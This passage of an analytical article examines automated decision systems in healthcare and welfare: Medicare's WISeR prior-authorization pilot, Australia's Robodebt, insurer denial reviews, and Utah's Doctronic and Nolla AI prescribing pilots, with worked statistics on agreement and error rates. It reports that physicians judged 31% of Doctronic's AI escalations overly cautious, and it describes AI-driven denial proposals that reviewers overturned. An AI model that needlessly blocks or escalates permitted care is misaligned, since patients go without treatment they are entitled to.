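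The best evidence so far compares the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the pilot's first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. Services that did not need authorization showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. But a model that refused requests at random would also reduce procedures, and Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

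In Texas, about 62% of requests received approval at first, and the share rose to 84% after a physician reviewed the refusals, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The physicians therefore reversed about 58% of the initial refusals (22 of every 38), so they were clearly not just confirming them. Either the first step was poor at identifying unnecessary care or many requests lacked documents that clinics later supplied. In either case, patients may have waited for treatment that Medicare would cover.

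The pilot has also had administrative problems. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit, and reports widespread delays, denials and accounts of harm to patients. EFF opposes the pilot's current safeguards, so its selection of examples is not neutral. But TechTarget reports that within three months Medicare itself had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems.

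In June 2026, members of Congress asked Medicare for data on each state, including decision times, the share of requests refused or dismissed, and appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Medicare should also publish how often clinicians overrule a refusal the software recommends, and how often a second clinician, working without the software's output, agrees with the first clinician's decision.

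### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI and very little mathematics. The welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment benefits every fortnight and reduces them according to the person's earnings in that fortnight. The tax office had yearly earnings figures. Centrelink staff had long compared the two sets of earnings to find people who might have been overpaid, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask employers for payslips.

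In 2015 the government began to automate this work. The new system spread the earnings in a person's tax records evenly across fortnights and sent a letter asking the person to explain any discrepancy, sometimes from years earlier. If the person did not reply or no longer had the payslips, Centrelink could use the average to calculate a debt. The comparison, which had previously been advice to an investigator, now produced the debt unless the person could disprove it.

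Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights and receives a hypothetical benefit of A$550 in each. Under simplified rules, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| For each fortnight out of work | Using her real earnings | Using the average |
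|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | A$450 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit received | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she was paid exactly what she was owed. The average also understates her income while she was working, but this does not offset the debt because she claimed no benefits then. The calculation would be correct for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with casual or seasonal work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

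A rule this simple would fall outside the American bank regulators' definition of a model, but it needed validation as much as any credit score does. Centrelink could have taken a few hundred people whose payslips it already had and compared their real debts with the ones that averaging produced. It also needed a lawyer to confirm that the law allowed a debt based on an average, because no accuracy test could have shown that.

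Removing the investigators let Centrelink go from about 20,000 of these interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money. The Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 that added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

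In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was probably unlawful. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the underlying rules.

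### Signs that the advice has become the decision

Review time is the easiest sign to measure. It limits what a reviewer could have checked, since nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But a long review can still be poor, and a short one is enough if the reviewer only needs to check whether a code appears on a list. An insurer should therefore time a careful doctor on a sample of cases and investigate reviewers who are much faster.

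The reviewer also needs evidence that the model did not use. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that claims marked for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's sex. A doctor who sees only the two codes and the policy can catch a software fault but cannot tell that an unusual patient needed the test. If reviewers have access to the patient's file, the insurer should record whether they open it.

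Penalties for disagreement can make even a well-informed reviewer ineffective. Firing staff who depart from a forecast, as the plaintiffs allege happened at UnitedHealth, can deter overrides without a formal ban. Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. Doctors scored on speed have a reason not to open files if doing so slows them down. An organisation that wants real review should judge reviewers by whether their decisions were right, including the ones that cost it money.

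A low override rate isn't conclusive by itself. Suppose two insurers each use software that proposes 1,000 denials, and each insurer's doctors overturn 20 of them, or 2%.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong proposals the doctors overturn | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong denials sent to patients | 0 | 180 |

The first insurer's doctors catch every mistake, while the second insurer's doctors miss nine out of ten. A high rate can be just as misleading. The 58% in Texas, for example, might reflect careful physicians, bad software or missing paperwork.

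Appeals don't show how many proposals were wrong, because they cover only the people who appeal. The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. In 2021, customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials, according to federal data reported by PBS News Hour. If patients appealed 200 of 100,000 denials and won 180, the reversal rate would be 90%, but we would not know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

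Even a higher appeal rate leaves a wide range of possible error rates. ProPublica reported that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 16% of all refusals were therefore overturned, although some patients may have won by sending new documents. In WISeR, a formal appeal is possible only after the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim, according to DLA Piper (2026). The appeal figures therefore exclude patients who give up on treatment after a refusal.

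Reversals are useful only if the organisation learns from them. From 2017, members of an Australian tribunal rejected debts based on averaging, but the government did not challenge their rulings in a higher court and kept using the method for other people. In the nH Predict case, UnitedHealth said in its court answer that a patient, Frank Perry, received a notice ending coverage on 10 May 2023 and won a reversal on 13 May. The next notice is dated 15 May. His condition may have changed in between, but a quick second denial should prompt someone to check whether the reviewer considered why the first was overturned.

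Independent doctors can estimate the error rate much better by reviewing a random sample of signed denials with the full record, without seeing the model's output. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recounts that the US health department's inspector general examined a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. An insurer that sampled 200 denials and found 26 wrong would know that its true error rate was probably between 9% and 18%, whether or not any of those patients had appealed.

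## Utah's staged move from AI advice to AI prescribing

Utah and Doctronic, a telehealth company, have agreed in writing on how an AI system could move from advising physicians to deciding on prescription renewals itself. Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in the state in January 2026. At first, a physician must approve every renewal. If the results are good enough, the AI will send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians will eventually check only a sample.

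Utah normally reserves this job for licensed clinicians. But its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with the relevant regulator not to enforce such a rule against one company for a limited time, while the state studies whether to change it. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

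### What the AI may renew

The AI may renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs. Many are vitamins, allergy tablets and laxatives, but the list also includes antidepressants, diabetes drugs, birth control and blood thinners.

A renewal has four steps:

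1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

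The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, other information conflicts, the case exceeds preset limits on complexity, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

If the software can't identify the patient or read the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. These patients may go without their medicine, so Doctronic should count them in its results, as a clinic should count people who get no result from an automated eye test.

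The AI also depends heavily on what patients tell it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that, unlike a pharmacist, the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

### Three phases and a changing count

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases:

- Phase one covers the first 250 patients. A Utah physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
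- Phase two covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI sends the renewals, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- Phase three covers everyone after that. Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In phase one, no renewal goes to the pharmacy unless the physician acts, so the AI is an advisory model. It becomes a decision-making model in phase two, when renewals start to go ahead unless somebody stops them. Phase three only reduces the checking.

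Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, with the company reviewing a 10% sample of cases instead of all of them. In April 2026, the state said a clinician was still reviewing prescriptions soon after the AI issued them, which fits the agreement better.

The state has also changed how it applies the 250 threshold. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot would originally have advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, although the agreement counts patients. Now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. The FAQ doesn't define the groups. If they are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, Doctronic would need 2,250 reviewed prescriptions to move all of them to phase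 two.

The new count is better, because good results with allergy tablets are weak evidence about blood thinners. But the cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs. Common statins could supply most of its 250 prescriptions, while a less common heart failure drug might supply only two or three. Counting prescriptions also gives weaker evidence than counting patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that many users return for a second or third renewal. If each patient renewed two drugs, 250 prescriptions would come from 125 people, and one mistake in a patient's medical history could affect both renewals.

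The pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ran until October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

The agreement sets no minimum results for moving from one phase to the next. For phase one, Doctronic must report three measures: how many eligible requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. A higher approval rate isn't necessarily better, since an AI that approved every request would score 100%.

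### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The AI escalated the remaining 28%, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

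The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 |

The physicians agreed with the AI in 848 of the 1,000 cases, or 85%. By comparison, a program that approved every request would have agreed with them in 742 cases, or 74%. That count includes the 87 prescriptions that the physicians thought the AI had escalated unnecessarily, and assumes they would have renewed them.

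The share of doubtful cases the AI caught is a more useful measure. Physicians wanted more information in 258 cases (65 + 193), and the AI had escalated 193 of these, or 75%. In phase two, the other 65 prescriptions would go to the pharmacy before any physician saw them.

The state also reported a higher agreement figure. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended renewal, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post, cites this figure in calling the results "very reasonable".

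However, only the disagreements got a second opinion. Suppose a second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and also approved 91%. If 97% were approved by at least one physician, then 91 + 91 − 97 = 85% were approved by both. The agreement rate would be 97% if one approval were enough and 85% if both were required.

In this example the physicians agree with each other 88% of the time, because both approve 85% of the renewals and both question 3%. That is close to their 91% agreement with the AI. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, likewise reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but physicians and the AI can agree and still be wrong.

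The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. They also received each case after the AI had made its recommendation, and doctors who see an AI's answer often defer to it. Doctronic could measure this effect by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and checking whether agreement falls. The state has started an independent review, which should help with the conflict of interest.

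The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient on a blood thinner has black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, but the AI doesn't ask about them, the physician may see no reason to refuse the renewal. The agreement requires reviewers to check the accuracy of the medication history, but they can do this only partly from the AI's conversation with the patient. A better test would be for independent physicians to interview a random sample of patients and compare what they learn with what the AI gathered.

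Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has cited an even higher figure, saying the AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases. The agreement cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its top diagnosis matched in 81%. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because choosing a treatment for a sudden illness is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

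Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. That could help the 87 patients whose cases the AI escalated unnecessarily, but the AI might also renew prescriptions in some of the 193 cases it was right to escalate. Tuning would change the decision rule, so Doctronic would have to measure agreement again. The state has said it is in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

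### What a clean record can show

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page on the pilot. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its AI and physicians and rated their risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". But physicians had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of reported incidents doesn't show how safe the AI would be without them.

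Suppose physicians review 250 independent cases and find no serious errors by the AI. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this happening is

(1 − p)^250.

An AI that made serious errors in about 1.2% of cases, or one in 84, would still have a 5% chance of getting through all 250 cases without one. This upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, it falls to 0.24%, which would still allow up to 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

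These limits apply only if the AI doesn't change, but the agreement provides for regular updates and for training on clinical outcomes. If Doctronic changed the model after the first 250 patients, the 1,250 cases would come from two different systems. TechTarget reports that in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which vendors significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than it first received.

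The monthly samples in phase three should be enough to detect common problems. If physicians would question 9% of renewals, a 5% to 10% sample of 10,000 renewals would include about 45 to 90 such cases.

Rare errors are much harder to find. An error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals would happen about twice in 10,000. If it happened exactly twice, a 5% to 10% sample would have about a 10% to 19% chance of including at least one case. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, physicians would need to review about 15,000 renewals. With a 10% sample, they would reach that number only after 150,000 renewals, about 30 of which would have the error.

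Reviewers could find more of the dangerous errors without doing more reviews. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners. A 10% sample requires 1,000 reviews, which is enough to check all 500 of those and another 500 chosen at random from the rest.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes extra checks for riskier drugs. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, warning signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit after about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. The office also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The state has since removed it, along with butalbital, a sedative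 used in headache tablets.

Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every patient conversation. If this check caught half of the serious errors, it would find on average one of the two in 10,000 renewals, at least five times as many as the human sample would. Doctronic would first have to measure how many of the prescribing AI's own errors the check catches.

### Nolla's 95% requirement

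The state set clearer conditions for Nolla Health, whose acne pilot it announced on 5 October 2026. Nolla's app scores acne severity from photographs of the face taken from five angles, then chooses a treatment, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The app can write first prescriptions as well as renewals. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each stage.

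| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew existing prescriptions | Start and renew prescriptions |
| Permitted drugs | 190, after two removals | 8 acne treatments for the skin |
| Review before issue | Originally 250 patients; now 250 prescriptions per medication group | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Later monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |
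| Pass marks in the agreement | None | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

A pass mark makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that mediocre results were good enough. But the state also has to define what counts as agreement with the AI. Doctronic's first results would fail a 95% requirement if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%), but would pass if either physician's approval were enough (97%). Two physicians will review each of Nolla's early prescriptions, so the state should decide before looking at the results whether both must agree.

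The first stage is also small. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

A hard stop is a rule that prevents the app from prescribing, for example when the patient is pregnant, is under 18 or has severe acne. The requirement to miss none may be a weak test. If only ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, an AI that misses 26% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of catching all ten. Nolla could test these rules much more thoroughly by running several hundred invented patients through the app before launch.

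Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours, and after one occurs, a physician must again review every prescription before it goes out, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Doctronic agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time but doesn't specify an event that would automatically return the AI to phase one.

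HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, which should make the reviews more independent than Doctronic's. The state is also setting up a network of outside evaluators, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Utah has approved refill pilots by Legion Health and August AI and a pelvic physical therapy pilot by Expect Fitness, and its slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals.

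### The medical board's demand and the legal objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it was live. In a letter on 20 April, it urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and interactions, and adjust the dose if necessary. Without this review, patients might stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

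The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. Officials invited the board to review the data and future proposals, and the state and the board later formed a joint working group.

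The physician review is a good answer to the board's concern about phase one, but it doesn't address the later phases. The American College of Physicians made this distinction in its letter, acknowledging the current reviews but objecting to AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) raises a similar concern that human review could become "episodic rather than continuous". It cites Mello's article and another by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to the state's reply to the board, in phase two physicians would still review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in phase three they would review a random sample. The AI would also keep escalating difficult cases, and patients would still need regular appointments with a physician.

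It is also unclear whether the pilot is legal. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, though a future FDA could take a different view. Holland & Knight point out that Utah can't waive the federal law that requires a prescription for certain drugs, or the FDA's authority over medical devices.

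Each prescription still carries a licensed physician's name. The state presents this as a way to keep someone accountable, but its agreement also protects Doctronic's physicians from certain state enforcement if they rely on the AI and serve only as the named prescriber. In phase three, most prescriptions would carry the name of a physician who had never looked at the case, so the name would add no medical check. This is more open than Cigna's process, where a signature implied a review.

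The physician's name also doesn't settle who pays if a patient is harmed. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for AI renewals. It now reports that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry insurance for AI-related risks or self-insure. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

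### The case for easier renewals

Doctronic's supporters argue that the current system also harms patients. Someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment may skip doses and risk a stroke, Medical Economics (2026) reports. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. An executive at Intermountain Health, one of the state's largest health systems, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

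The memo also compares the AI with current practice, which is often less careful than the board's letter suggests. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refill requests without looking closely at recent tests. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. Requiring the AI to have a patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a higher standard than some existing services.

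The office admits that this comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past test results and other records are also most useful in treating long-term illness. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both.

One of its reasons was that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. This is not entirely convincing, because the memo itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins, and both medicines are on the list. The patient's own doctor may also not learn of the renewal directly, because Doctronic sends the information to Surescripts but leaves patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

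The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, which would be about 37,500 deaths. But his examples include people who can't afford their medicine, and faster renewals don't make drugs cheaper. On its page about the pilot, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

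An invented example shows why the state needs to measure benefits and errors together. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals, and 500 are for patients who would otherwise have run out of medicine. If one in 100 of those gaps would have caused serious harm, the AI prevents five cases. If it makes a harmful error once in 5,000 renewals, it causes two, so patients are better off overall. But it would cause 24 if its harmful error rate were 0.24%, a rate that 1,250 reviews without a serious error couldn't rule out.

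While physicians are still reviewing every renewal, the state could randomly assign eligible patients to the AI service or to help with an ordinary renewal, then compare how many days each group goes without medicine. This would give a much better estimate of how many gaps in medication the AI prevents. The state would still need far more than 1,250 reviewed cases to estimate the harm from rare errors.
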